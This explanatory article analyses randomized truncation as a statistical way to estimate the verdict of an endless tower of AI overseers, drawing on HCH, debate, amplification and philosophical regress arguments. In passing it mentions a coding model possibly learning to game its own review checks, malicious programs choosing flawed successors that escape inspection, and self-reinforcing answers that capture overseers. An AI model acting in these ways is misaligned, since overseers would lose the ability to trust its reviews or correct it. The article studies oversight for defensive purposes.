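# Randomized truncation and the infinite regress in recursive AI oversight

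## What is the infinite regress in AI oversight?

Overseeing an AI system means judging its output so that people can correct it, train it or decide whether to rely on it. As AI systems take on tasks that people cannot easily check, developers use other AI systems to help with the judging. Those systems can be wrong too, so something should check them, and something should check that check, and so on in an infinite regress. Randomized truncation is a statistical method that might handle this regress. It stops the chain of checks at a random depth, then reweights the result so that its average equals the result the endless chain would give.

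The problem already arises in everyday programming. An engineer who asks an AI system for a program may get back far more code than she can read carefully, so she asks a second AI system to look for bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that reads every proposed code change inside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the company's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code. But the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks. One of their tests also used only bugs that people had already identified. When the reviewer reports something new, a person still has to check whether it is right.

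The arrangement is common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Most organizations also have developers look over the code, so the chain of review usually ends with a person, but only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

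### Why human feedback is not enough

A standard way to improve a language model's behavior is to have people rate its outputs and then train it to produce outputs that score well. This depends on the raters being able to tell good work from bad. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one such contract does what the client wanted, and training needs many ratings. Some tasks are even harder to judge, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call "beyond human scale". People might judge the results after several years, but training on such delayed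 feedback would be very slow. Training on a quicker proxy can teach the model to score well on the proxy without doing the task well.

Raters can struggle with much smaller tasks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The human raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, and an AI rater with a search engine 87.7%. (The people came from an online recruitment pool that did not select for fact-checking skill, so professionals might have done better.)

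The obvious remedy is to give the human rater an AI-written critique. In the contract example, a second AI system points to a few lines that contain a flaw, and a lawyer can judge those lines quickly. Shah and colleagues note that the rater may be unable to tell whether the critique is accurate, and that one answer is to have an AI critique the critique. The same problem can arise with each new critique, so this reasoning gives no point at which to stop.

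### Amplification, distillation, HCH and debate

Amplification lets a human or a model consult copies of a model on subquestions to produce better answers. In the notation of Christiano and colleagues, H is the human, X is the current model, and Amplify^H(X) is the two working together. H splits a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. The hope is that Amplify^H(X) does somewhat better than X alone.

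Distillation preserves the gain from amplification by training X to predict, in one step, what Amplify^H(X) would answer. H then consults the improved X, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and X learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. However, they used a hand-written program in place of H, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems in this way.

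HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized endpoint of amplification. Pace's entry *Humans Consulting HCH* credits the idea to Paul Christiano. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer with the machine's help. He is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Nobody can run HCH. It defines what amplification is meant to approximate, though it may not define a unique answer.

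In debate, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge, often a person, decides between them. The tree of possible arguments is far too large to read, so the judge follows one line of argument and relies on the opponents to steer toward the weak points. Shah and colleagues say the key requirement is that avoiding being caught in a lie must be harder than refuting one. Whether that holds is still a research question, and protocols differ in how they try to ensure it.

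### The tower of overseers

These schemes differ in who consults whom, but a simplified picture captures the regress they share. A *tower of overseers* is a sequence of judges in which each consults the one below before giving a verdict. Suppose the engineer wants to know the probability that her program has no serious bugs. She is the top overseer. Below her is an AI reviewer, below that a second reviewer who checks the first one's findings, and so on. Any actual run has to stop at some level, and the overseer there must answer without help. That answer is the *base answer*.

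The *depth-n verdict*, Y_n, is the top overseer's verdict when the tower ends after n levels. At depth 0, the engineer judges alone. At depth 1, she first reads the report of a reviewer who worked alone. At depth 2, a second reviewer checks the first reviewer's findings before the engineer reads the report, but Y_2 is still the engineer's verdict. Adding a level at the bottom can change the judgments at every level above it, because the first reviewer may withdraw a finding and the engineer may then change her mind.

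The *limit verdict*, Y, is the value that Y_n approaches as n grows, if there is one. The *correction* Δ_n is the change that level n makes, Y_n − Y_(n−1), with Δ_0 = Y_0 to start things off. Adding the corrections up to level n gives back Y_n, and adding all of them gives Y. Here is an invented and unusually tidy example, in which the limit verdict is 0.80 and each level halves the remaining distance:

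| Depth n | Who gives the base answer | Y_n | Δ_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | First reviewer | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Second reviewer | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Third reviewer | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The example treats each Y_n as a fixed number, although a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

A limit verdict is what a particular tower would conclude, and it can be false. If the engineer and all the reviewers share a blind spot, adding levels will lead to the same mistake. Shah and colleagues aim for the feedback a person would give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons and could reflect without limit. The limit verdict is at best a stand-in for that feedback. The numerical examples in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also give some reason for caution about stacking overseers. In them, nested oversight succeeded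 less than 52% of the time against systems 400 Elo points stronger than the baseline overseer (Elo is the rating scale used in chess).

### Expectation, bias and variance

Stopping a tower at random makes the reported number random, so we need some statistical terms to describe how good it is. The *expectation* of a random quantity is its average over very many repetitions. For a roll of a fair die, it is 3.5. A method of estimating a quantity is *unbiased* if the expectation of its estimates equals that quantity. For example, someone who doesn't know the die's expectation could estimate it by rolling once and reporting the result. Her report will often be far off, but the method is unbiased because such reports average 3.5 over many repetitions.

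Or she could always say 3. The *bias* of an estimate is its expectation minus the quantity sought, in this case −0.5. Its *variance* is its average squared distance from its expectation, which is zero if she always says 3 and 35/12, or about 2.9, for a single roll.

The average squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. By that measure, one roll (2.9) is much worse than always saying 3 (0.25). But the average of k independent rolls has a variance of about 2.9/k, so it beats the constant answer from twelve rolls onward and keeps improving. Repeating the constant answer leaves its error of 0.5 unchanged.

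Cutting a tower at a fixed depth is like always saying 3. In the table, stopping at depth 2 gives 0.70 on every run, which is 0.10 too low, and repeating the run does not reduce the error. Randomized truncation is more like rolling the die, except that a badly designed random stopping rule may have infinite variance. "Unbiased" here means unbiased for the limit verdict, so randomized truncation does not change any gap between the limit verdict and the truth.

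### Three responses to the regress

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg trace the regress back to an ancient worry that knowledge needs good reasons, which need good reasons in turn. Someone building an oversight system can respond to it in roughly three ways.

The usual choice is to cut the tower at a fixed depth. Debates between language models often run for three to five rounds, according to *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building AI judges. A fixed depth makes the amount of computation predictable, but the size of the resulting bias is unknown because nobody has run the deeper levels. Statisticians face the same problem with infinite models. *Variational Russian Roulette for Deep Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Xu, Srivastava and Sutton, 2019) notes that a fixed truncation level can be difficult to set, and proposes a form of random truncation instead.

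Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a stronger objection to finite towers in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper argues that any supervisor able to audit a fully general AI system must itself be fully general, so the same undecidability returns at each level and no finite tower gives an unconditional certificate of safety. This result concerns guarantees that can never fail, so it does not rule out the more modest goal of estimating a given tower's verdict on a given program. But randomized truncation does not provide an unconditional certificate.

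Another response is to let each overseer pass down only questions smaller than the one it received, so that the chain must end at questions someone can answer unaided. Christiano and colleagues hope a human can do something like this with a question about a hundred-page design document, by repeatedly splitting the question into pieces that depend on less of the document until only isolated facts remain. Below that depth, every correction is exactly zero. This is probably the best option where it works, but some checks do not lead to smaller questions. Whether line 40 of a program handles an empty list is a smaller question than whether the program is correct, but whether the reviewer who vouched for line 40 is reliable may not be.

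The remaining option is to stop at random and correct for it. Suppose the engineer tosses a coin before adding each level, including the first, and continues only on heads. Randomized truncation scales up each correction to make up for the runs that stop too early to include it. Every run still ends after finitely many levels, and with the numbers in the table the average is the correct 0.80. If she just reported the verdict she had when the coin came up tails, which is called *unweighted random stopping*, the average would be about 0.53, because half of all runs end at her own unaided guess.

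### How this differs from auditing a random sample

Randomized truncation chooses at random how deep the checking of a single case goes, and the result is an estimate of the limit verdict for that case. This differs from the random checking used in tax audits and factory inspections, where an auditor picks some cases at random, checks them to a fixed standard, and typically uses the results to estimate the error rate across all cases.

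Much practical work on rationing oversight addresses which cases to check. Jain and colleagues sent a sentence to human raters only when the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those 280 sentences, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. The combined system reached 89.3% accuracy on the full set, slightly above the AI rater alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also addresses when to apply oversight, as distinct from how to make it effective. An organization could choose cases by confidence and then draw a random depth of oversight for each one.

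### The status of the idea

The estimators are established. *Russian Roulette and Splitting*, a section of a computer graphics textbook, treats random stopping as a standard way to make simulations more efficient. The closest statistical relative of a tower of judges is probably the problem in *Optimal randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for repeatedly nested expectations* (2023), which is to estimate an average that depends on another average, and so on for a fixed number of layers. That paper applies randomized truncation recursively and gets an unbiased estimate with an amount of computation that is optimal under suitable assumptions.

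As of December 2026, there appears to be no published oversight scheme that stops a tower of overseers at random and reweights the corrections. The closest work is *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which controls how much computation a debate between language models uses with a sequential test, a classical rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to stop. Such a test stops based on the evidence so far, whereas randomized truncation in its basic form draws the depth without looking at the answers. The tower notation and the application of randomized truncation estimators to it are therefore theoretical, derived from the statistics and not yet tested on real overseers.

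## Does an infinite tower of overseers reach a definite conclusion?

Randomized truncation estimates the limit verdict, so that verdict must exist. Whether it does depends on how each overseer's answer responds to the answer from the level below. Some towers settle on the same value whatever the base answer is, some pass the base answer up unchanged, and some never settle.

Suppose every overseer produces its answer by applying the same rule F to the answer from the level below. Then Y_n, the answer at level n, is F applied n times to the base answer Y_0. If these answers converge and F is continuous, their limit is a *fixed point* of F, an answer that one more level of the same oversight would leave unchanged.

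In HCH, a person who receives one question may ask the machine a different one, so F has to act on a table of answers, one for every possible question, rather than on a single verdict. Given a table T, the person answers each question in turn, looking up anything he likes in T, and his replies form a new table, F(T). HCH is supposed to be a table that F reproduces exactly.

### A tower that settles

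Suppose the engineer sends her program to a tower in which each overseer either approves or rejects it. An overseer approves with probability 0.95 if the level below approved, and with probability 0.45 if it did not. (These numbers are invented.) Let Y_n be the probability that the top overseer approves when the tower has depth n. Then

Y_n = 0.95 × Y_(n−1) + 0.45 × (1 − Y_(n−1)) = 0.45 + 0.5 × Y_(n−1).

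If the base answer is a coin toss, so that Y_0 = 0.5, the next values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. In general Y_n = 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5^n, and the limit verdict is 0.9. Other base answers lead to the same place:

| Depth n | Y_n if Y_0 = 0 | Y_n if Y_0 = 0.5 | Y_n if Y_0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.8 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.85 | 0.913 |
| 5 | 0.872 | 0.888 | 0.903 |
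| 10 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Each overseer's behavior can be split into three cases: with probability 0.45 she approves regardless of the level below, with probability 0.05 she rejects regardless, and with probability 0.5 she copies the level below. The verdict at the top is therefore that of the highest overseer who decides independently, and she approves with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The base answer matters only if all n overseers copy the level below them, which has probability 0.5^n.

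F is a *contraction*, which means there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two answers x and y, the distance between F(x) and F(y) is at most c times the distance between x and y. Here c = 0.5. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because F would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. Each correction is also at most c times the size of the one before, so the corrections add up to a finite total and Y_n converges. This convergence assumes that the set of possible answers has no gaps, which is true of the probabilities from 0 to 1. So there is exactly one limit verdict, whatever the base answer.

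If c is known, the distance between a finite tower and its limit can also be bounded. It is at most c/(1 − c) times the size of the last correction. With c = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so after a last correction of 0.05 the limit is no more than 0.05 away. With c = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so after a last correction of 0.01 the tower could still be as much as 0.19 from its limit. A small last correction is therefore weak evidence by itself that the tower is close to its limit. Whether real overseers behave like contractions, and with what c, is an empirical question.

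A tower whose questions keep getting smaller also reaches a definite conclusion, even without a contraction. Suppose the task is to add up 100 numbers, and each overseer can add only two. An overseer with a longer list splits it in half, asks for the sum of each half, and adds the replies. Seven levels down, every list contains a single number and no overseer needs to ask anything. So Y_7 is exactly right, Y_8 is the same, and no overseer uses a base answer. This requires a measure of size that cannot shrink forever, such as the length of a list.

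### Chains of reasons

Philosophers argued for decades about almost the same calculation, but about reasons instead of overseers. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis held that "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." He reasoned that if a claim is only probable given a second claim, which is only probable given a third, and so on, we must multiply infinitely many numbers below 1. He thought the product would go to zero, so the chain must end in something certain.

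Hans Reichenbach pointed out that this leaves out a term. A claim can be true even if the reason offered for it is false, just as an overseer in the example above may approve a program that the level below rejected. Bertrand Russell had independently made the same mistake, and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis still doubted that the missing term would help, and asked for a proof that such a regress could converge to anything other than zero. Reichenbach apparently had not given one by the time he died in 1953.

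Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that a claim supported by an endless chain of reasons can have a definite probability. A claim has probability α if its reason is true and β if its reason is false. When α and β are the same at every step, the claim's overall probability is β/(1 − α + β). With α = 0.95 and β = 0.45, that is 0.9. The starting point has less influence on the result as the chain gets longer, which they call "fading foundations".

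The fading can be slow. In their main illustration, a bacterium has some trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she did not, so c = 0.95 and the limit is 0.8. If an ancestor eleven generations back certainly lacked the trait, the descendant has it with probability 0.345, compared with 0.914 if the ancestor certainly had it. With an ancestor 101 generations back, the two probabilities are 0.796 and 0.801. A tower whose overseers nearly always defer to the level below would behave in the same way, so if it were cut off at about ten levels, its output would mostly reflect the base answer.

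Atkinson and Peijnenburg also let α and β vary along the chain, as they would with real overseers. For each overseer, let γ = α − β, which measures how much her chance of approving depends on the verdict below. The influence of the base answer on the top verdict is the product of all the γs. If each γ is between 0 and 1, this product goes to zero exactly when the sum of the 1 − γ terms is infinite. In one of their examples the product falls only as 1/(n + 1), so there is a unique limit (0.75) even though no single c below 1 bounds γ at every level.

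In another of their examples, the product never falls below one half. The top overseer approves with probability 11/12 if the level below approves and 1/6 if it doesn't. For the next overseer down, the probabilities are 35/36 and 1/12, and overseers further down are increasingly deferential. If the base level approves with a fixed probability p, the probability that the top overseer approves tends to 3/8 + p/2 as levels are added. That limit can be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875, depending on p, and no number of extra levels will narrow the range. I suspect this is a realistic danger. A reviewer can investigate whether a program has a bug, but an overseer fifteen levels down has to judge whether someone's check of someone's check was careful, and she may have little to go on except what she is told.

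### Towers that do not settle, or settle on anything

If Hugh, the person in Christiano's description of HCH, passes every question on to the machine unchanged, the simulated Hugh does the same, and nobody ever works on the question. Then F(x) = x, so every answer is a fixed point and the infinite process has no particular answer. A finite tower of any depth returns its base answer.

If each overseer always reverses the verdict below, then from a base answer of 0.3 the probability of approval alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. There is a fixed point at 0.5, but the tower never gets closer to it. The corrections alternate between +0.4 and −0.4, so their sum does not converge, and randomized truncation has no mean to estimate. This happens only when the reversal is perfect. If each overseer reverses the verdict 90% of the time and otherwise agrees with it, the result is a contraction with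 c = 0.8, and the verdicts oscillate around 0.5 as they converge to it.

Deterministic versions of HCH must end in a cycle. If there are just ten possible questions, each with a yes-or-no answer, there are only 2^10 = 1,024 possible tables of answers, so a tower of 1,024 levels must have produced some table twice. If the person always responds to the same table in the same way, the tables then repeat in a loop. A loop of length one is a definite conclusion, but a longer loop is the reverser's problem again. The same argument works for all messages below some maximum length, such as 10 kilobytes, though it could then take an astronomically large number of levels to reach a repeat. Training each layer on a random mixture of several earlier ones might smooth a cycle into a stable distribution of answers, but the answers drawn from it could still vary.

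Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a more worrying example, because nothing in it looks unstable. A person gets the question "what is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 3. He asks a second person for 2 × 100, with a budget of 2. She asks a third person for 100 + 100, with a budget of 1. The third person cannot consult anyone and says 150, and the others pass that answer up. A larger budget only adds more trips around the loop, and the person at the top still says 150 as long as the last person does.

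The corrections in this tower are all zero, just as they are in the tower that has finished adding its 100 numbers, so watching the verdicts as the depth increases would not tell the two apart. Changing the base answer would. If the last person says 200 instead, the circular tower returns 200, whereas the tower that has reached single numbers returns the same sum as before. Shah attributes the problem partly to missing context: people lower down do not see the questions asked higher up, so they cannot notice that they are going in circles. (In debate, one proposed remedy is to charge debaters for pursuing a claim further, so that a circular argument costs them points.)

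A tower may have several possible limits even if every overseer does more than repeat the answer from the level below. Suppose each overseer consults three independent copies of the level below and goes with the majority. If each copy approves with probability x, the majority approves with probability 3x² − 2x³. A starting probability of 0.6 becomes 0.648, then 0.716, and eventually approaches 1, while a starting probability of 0.4 falls toward 0. Both limits are stable, and the starting probability determines which one the tower approaches. A small change in how the lowest overseer guesses can therefore reverse the verdict of an infinitely deep tower.

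Christiano accepts that HCH can have this problem. One questioner worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer again, which would make it a fixed point. Christiano replied that unless the chain of questions must end, specifying the person does not uniquely determine HCH, and there is a class of solutions. If one of them is bad, he thinks someone has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method finding the good one by itself. Randomized truncation takes the base answer as given and estimates the limit it leads to, if there is one, so it does not rule out bad solutions.

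### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

A similar regress arises for people who are unsure what they ought to do. Someone torn between two moral theories may look for a rule for acting under that uncertainty, but she may be unsure about that rule too and need a further rule for choosing between rules. *Metanormative Regress* (Tarsney, 2019) examines several ways out, including a convergence result by Philip Trammell.

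Trammell assumes that at each level the decision-maker takes only finitely many rules seriously, and that every rule scores the options on a common numerical scale. He also assumes the rules are "compromising", meaning that whenever the scores from the level below disagree, the new score falls strictly between the lowest and the highest. The range of scores then narrows at each level. This does not yet guarantee a single answer, because a range can keep narrowing forever without its width approaching zero. Trammell deals with this either by extending the hierarchy beyond all the finite levels, or by also assuming that the rules respond smoothly to changes in the scores and that the correct rule is the same at every level.

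In one of his examples, an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The person gives equal credence to two rules, one that scores an option by its average and one that takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case. The first scores are 1/2 and 1/4. Applying both rules to those scores gives 3/8 and 5/16, and applying them again gives 11/32 and 21/64. The gap between the two scores shrinks by a factor of four each time, and both approach 1/3.

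Suppose she compares this option with one worth exactly 1/3. In the limit the two are equally good, but at every finite level one rule ranks the first option higher and the other ranks the second higher. The same can happen when an oversight decision depends on a threshold. If the engineer releases her program only when the tower's probability of approval is at least 0.9, the tower with base answer 0.5 falls short at every finite depth, even though its limit meets the threshold.

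Tarsney calls Trammell's results "interesting and important" but doubts that they solve the problem in general, because many rules that people defend break their conditions. For example, the popular rule of acting on whichever moral theory seems most probable does not compromise, because it adopts a single theory's score outright. Tarsney also considers a weaker hypothesis from Andrew Sepielli, confusingly named Contraction, that the set of options that might be permissible can only shrink as one goes up the levels. That would not be enough either, because someone who never completely rules anything out will keep every option in the set at every level.

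Tarsney himself stops the regress with a principle that applies to people whether or not they are certain of it. He argues that if every principle applied only to people who were certain of it, and reasonable people are never certain at any level, then no reasonable person could act rationally. He finds that unacceptable, so he concludes that at least one principle must apply regardless of belief. He proposes the enkratic principle, roughly that people should act in line with their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. The counterpart in oversight would be to give some overseer or procedure the final say despite remaining doubts about it. This is a reasonable way to end a regress, and probably what most organizations do in practice, but it doesn't reveal what conclusion further checking would have produced.

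### A settled verdict can be wrong

A map can be a contraction whether or not the program works. The limit of 0.9 in the running example follows entirely from the approval rates of 0.95 and 0.45. If the overseers approve at those rates even when there is a serious bug, the tower will approve 90% of buggy programs too. The limit is informative only to the extent that the rates depend on the program. If a serious bug lowered them to 0.6 and 0.1, for instance, the limit would fall to 0.2, and the tower would be of some use in detecting such bugs.

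A cautious-sounding rule can also produce a limit that is unique and independent of the base answer but useless. Suppose each overseer rejects whenever the level below rejects, and otherwise approves 99% of the time. Approval then requires every overseer to approve, so its probability is 0.99^n × Y_0, which tends to zero for every program, good or bad. Lewis's argument is correct in this special case, because the term he left out is zero. Trammell finds the same problem with rules he calls "stubborn". If a person gives even 1% credence at every level to judging options by their worst case, the worst case eventually determines the score.

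Philosophers also disagree about what the convergence of a chain of reasons establishes. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples give no reason to think an infinite regress justifies anyone's belief, once we look at the grounds that the people in them have for their beliefs. In the bacterium case, for example, the researchers learned the figures 0.99 and 0.04 from experiments, so arguably the experiments justify the conclusion of 0.8, and the infinite chain is only a way of calculating it. Similarly, the limit of a tower of overseers is worth trusting if there is independent evidence that each level tends to improve on the one below, and the tower's convergence is not such evidence.

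In *Learning Normativity* (2020), part of his work on feedback about feedback, Abram Demski starts from the observation that people cannot write down a perfect measure of good behavior for an AI system to learn from. The system could learn the measure, but then people need a measure of how well it learns that, and so on. Demski proposes to collapse all the levels into one. His building block is a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring few percent of a set of mostly safe options instead of taking the very best. Each pick can supply the scoring rule and the set of safe options for another round. The goal is a stationary distribution, a mixture of picks that a further round leaves unchanged.

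Demski warns that "there'll be lots of crazy fixed points", so people have to steer the process through its starting distribution. But malicious programs in that distribution could select harmless-looking successors with subtle flaws, and then disappear. An inspector who examined only the final distribution would find none of the malicious programs, even though they had determined the result.

Demski's revised version, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), repeats the process until another step adds nothing. He says there should be many internally consistent value systems, each with its own *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to it. These systems may be about equally easy to reach, and most would be catastrophic. Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. Picking from the top 10% of a distribution can raise the chance of catastrophe at most tenfold, but that bound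 gets worse with every round, and in the limit it guarantees nothing. Demski thinks a better argument might restore the guarantee if each round became good enough at spotting the dangers the previous round missed, but he does not have such an argument.

In the revised design, people give direct feedback in the first round, and the result is supposed to depend on it. But a contracting tower is well behaved because the effect of the base answer, including any human input to it, shrinks by a factor of c at each level and vanishes in the limit. People's judgment can then affect the limit only through F, as it does in HCH, where the human is present at every level.

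## How can stopping at random recover the value of an infinite sequence?

When a tower settles, its limit verdict is the sum of all its corrections. In the running example of overseers who approve or reject, with a coin toss as the base answer,

Y = Δ_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + Δ_3 + … = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.9.

Nobody can run infinitely many levels, so randomized truncation stops each run at a random level and gives extra weight to the terms that the run reaches. There are two standard ways to set the weights.

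### The Russian roulette estimator

*SUMO* (2020), a paper on fitting probabilistic models, builds this estimator by repeating one step. Suppose the engineer has the base answer, 0.5, and the remainder, which is the sum of all later corrections, is 0.4. She tosses a fair coin and reports 0.5 if it lands tails, or 0.5 plus twice the remainder, which is 1.3, if it lands heads. The two reports average 0.9, and half the time she does not need the remainder.

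When she does need it, it is still an infinite sum, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …, so she applies the trick again. She keeps the 0.2 and tosses another coin to decide whether to drop the later terms or double them once more. If she continues, she will sooner or later get tails and stop. A correction that takes n heads in a row to reach has a weight of 2^n when she reaches it.

With a general continuation probability s, a run reaches level n with probability P(N ≥ n) = s^n, so the weight is 1/s^n. The *Russian roulette estimator* is the sum of these weighted corrections up to the stopping level N:

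Z = Δ_0/P(N ≥ 0) + Δ_1/P(N ≥ 1) + Δ_2/P(N ≥ 2) + …, ending with the term for level N.

With s = 0.5, the weighted corrections after the base answer are 0.2/0.5, 0.1/0.25, 0.05/0.125 and so on, which all equal 0.4. So Z = 0.5 + 0.4N. It is 0.5 with probability 1/2, 0.9 with probability 1/4, 1.3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average of N is 1, so the average of Z is 0.9. A single run is unreliable, though, because half of all runs return the base answer and a quarter return 1.3 or more, which cannot be a probability.

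### The single-term estimator

The other standard estimator uses only one correction. The engineer draws N, computes Δ_N, and divides it by the probability of drawing exactly that level. With s = 0.5, P(N = n) is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If N = 0, the result is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and for every other N it is 0.8. Each result occurs half the time, so the average is again 0.9.

| N | Probability | Y_N, unweighted | Single-term | Russian roulette |
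|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Average over all N | | 0.633 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The single-term estimator needs only the verdicts Y_N and Y_(N−1), whereas Russian roulette needs every verdict from Y_0 to Y_N. He and Zheng (2026), in *Error analysis and optimal sample allocation for randomized unbiased estimation*, attribute the single-term estimator's wide use to its simple structure and easy implementation.

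*Unbiased Bayesian Inference for Population Markov Jump Processes via Random Truncations* (2015) introduces Russian roulette as a way to reduce the variance of the single-term estimator, but in this example it increases the variance. The single-term results stay within 0.1 of the limit because the chance of drawing each level is nearly proportional to the size of its correction. *Beyond Communication Overhead* (2025) uses a variant of the single-term estimator that always keeps the base value and draws just one of the later corrections. If the engineer draws levels 1, 2, 3 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, this variant returns 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 every time, because the probabilities are then exactly proportional to the corrections.

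Kahn and Mann (1957) point out in *Monte Carlo* that a scheme with no variance always exists, but that finding it takes at least as much computation as solving the original problem. In their dice example, they estimate the chance of rolling a total of three, which is 1/18, by biasing the dice so that every roll totals three and then weighting each roll by 1/18. Similarly, an engineer who knew that each correction was exactly half the one before could calculate the limit without any random draws.

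### Why the averages are right, and when they fail

The proof takes a few lines, and it also covers towers whose verdicts vary from run to run, in which case the target is the average limit verdict, E[Y]. Let 1(N ≥ n) equal 1 if the run reaches level n and 0 if it does not, so that its average is P(N ≥ n). Suppose also that N is independent of the verdicts. Then, summing over all n from 0 upward,

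E[Z] = E[Σ Δ_n × 1(N ≥ n)/P(N ≥ n)]
= Σ E[Δ_n] × P(N ≥ n)/P(N ≥ n)
= Σ E[Δ_n] = E[Y].

For the single-term estimator, the average is Σ P(N = n) × E[Δ_n]/P(N = n), which is the same sum. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (Beatson and Adams, 2019) treats both estimators as members of a larger family. Any weights give this sum on average if the average weight on each correction, counting zero for the runs that omit it, is exactly 1.

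Every level therefore needs some chance of being included. If the engineer never goes deeper than ten levels, both estimators average to Y_10 instead of the sequence's limit.

McLeish (2010), in *A general method for debiasing a Monte Carlo estimator*, relaxes the independence of N by letting the chance of continuing depend on what the run has produced so far. For instance, the engineer could always continue after a large correction and toss a coin to decide after a small one. She would then divide each correction by the probability of reaching it given the earlier verdicts.

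The second line of the proof also swaps an expectation with an infinite sum, which is not always valid. Rhee (2015), in *Perfect Estimation with Imperfect Samples*, gives a sufficient condition, which is that the average sizes of the corrections, E|Δ_n|, have a finite sum. A contraction with fixed verdicts satisfies this condition.

A tower can converge and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose the corrections are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The verdicts are then 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583 and so on, settling at about 0.693, but the sizes of the corrections add up to infinity. With a fair coin, the weights grow faster than the corrections shrink, and the Russian roulette estimator has no mean. Averaging more runs would not bring the engineer closer to 0.693.

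Random verdicts can cause the same failure in a tower that looks well behaved. Suppose the running example returns only "approve" (1) or "reject" (0), and the engineer gets Y_n and Y_(n−1) from separate runs. When n is large, each is an approval with probability close to 0.9, so the two disagree about 18% of the time. The average size of the corrections therefore stays near 0.18 instead of shrinking to zero, and the estimator again has no mean.

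Letting the two towers share their overseers' random choices solves this problem. Their results can then differ only if every shared overseer copies the level below, and the chance of that halves with each added level. The condition then holds, but the variance may still be infinite, so published theorems often assume something stronger. For example, He and Zheng require the sum of E[Δ_n²]/P(N = n) to be finite, which gives the single-term estimator the right average and a finite variance.

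### What unweighted random stopping estimates

If the engineer simply reports the verdict she has when she stops, every correction has a weight of 1 in the runs that reach it. Its average weight is then s^n, which is too small for every level after the first. In the running example, the average report is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.05 + … = 0.633.

This is how discounting works, with a payment n years away counted at s^n of its face value. The same number is also a mixture of finite towers. When s = 1/2, the mixture is half Y_0, a quarter Y_1, an eighth Y_2, and so on. The shallowest tower has the largest share for any s.

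Raising s brings the average report closer to the limit, but slowly. With s = 0.9, the average depth is 9 levels and the average report is 0.827. A tower cut at 9 levels would give 0.899. Random stopping does worse because a run that stops early loses more accuracy than a run that goes deeper gains. So without the weights, a fixed depth would give a better estimate of the limit verdict.

The figure of 0.633 is the limit verdict of a different tower, where half the time each overseer ignores the level below and tosses a coin instead. Someone who thinks deeper levels are less reliable might want a mixture like this. But then s represents how much deep oversight should count, and choosing it to save computation would change the answer. Unweighted stopping also reports only verdicts that some finite tower gave, so it never returns 1.3.

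### From matrix inversion to general sequences

The idea goes back to unpublished work by the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. George Forsythe and Richard Leibler described one version in 1950, as a way to invert a matrix. *Convergence Analysis of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Linear Solvers* addresses the related problem of solving x = Hx + b, where H is a matrix and b is a known list of numbers. The solution is the infinite sum b + Hb + H²b + … when that sum converges. The running example is the same equation with single numbers, H = 0.5 and b = 0.45.

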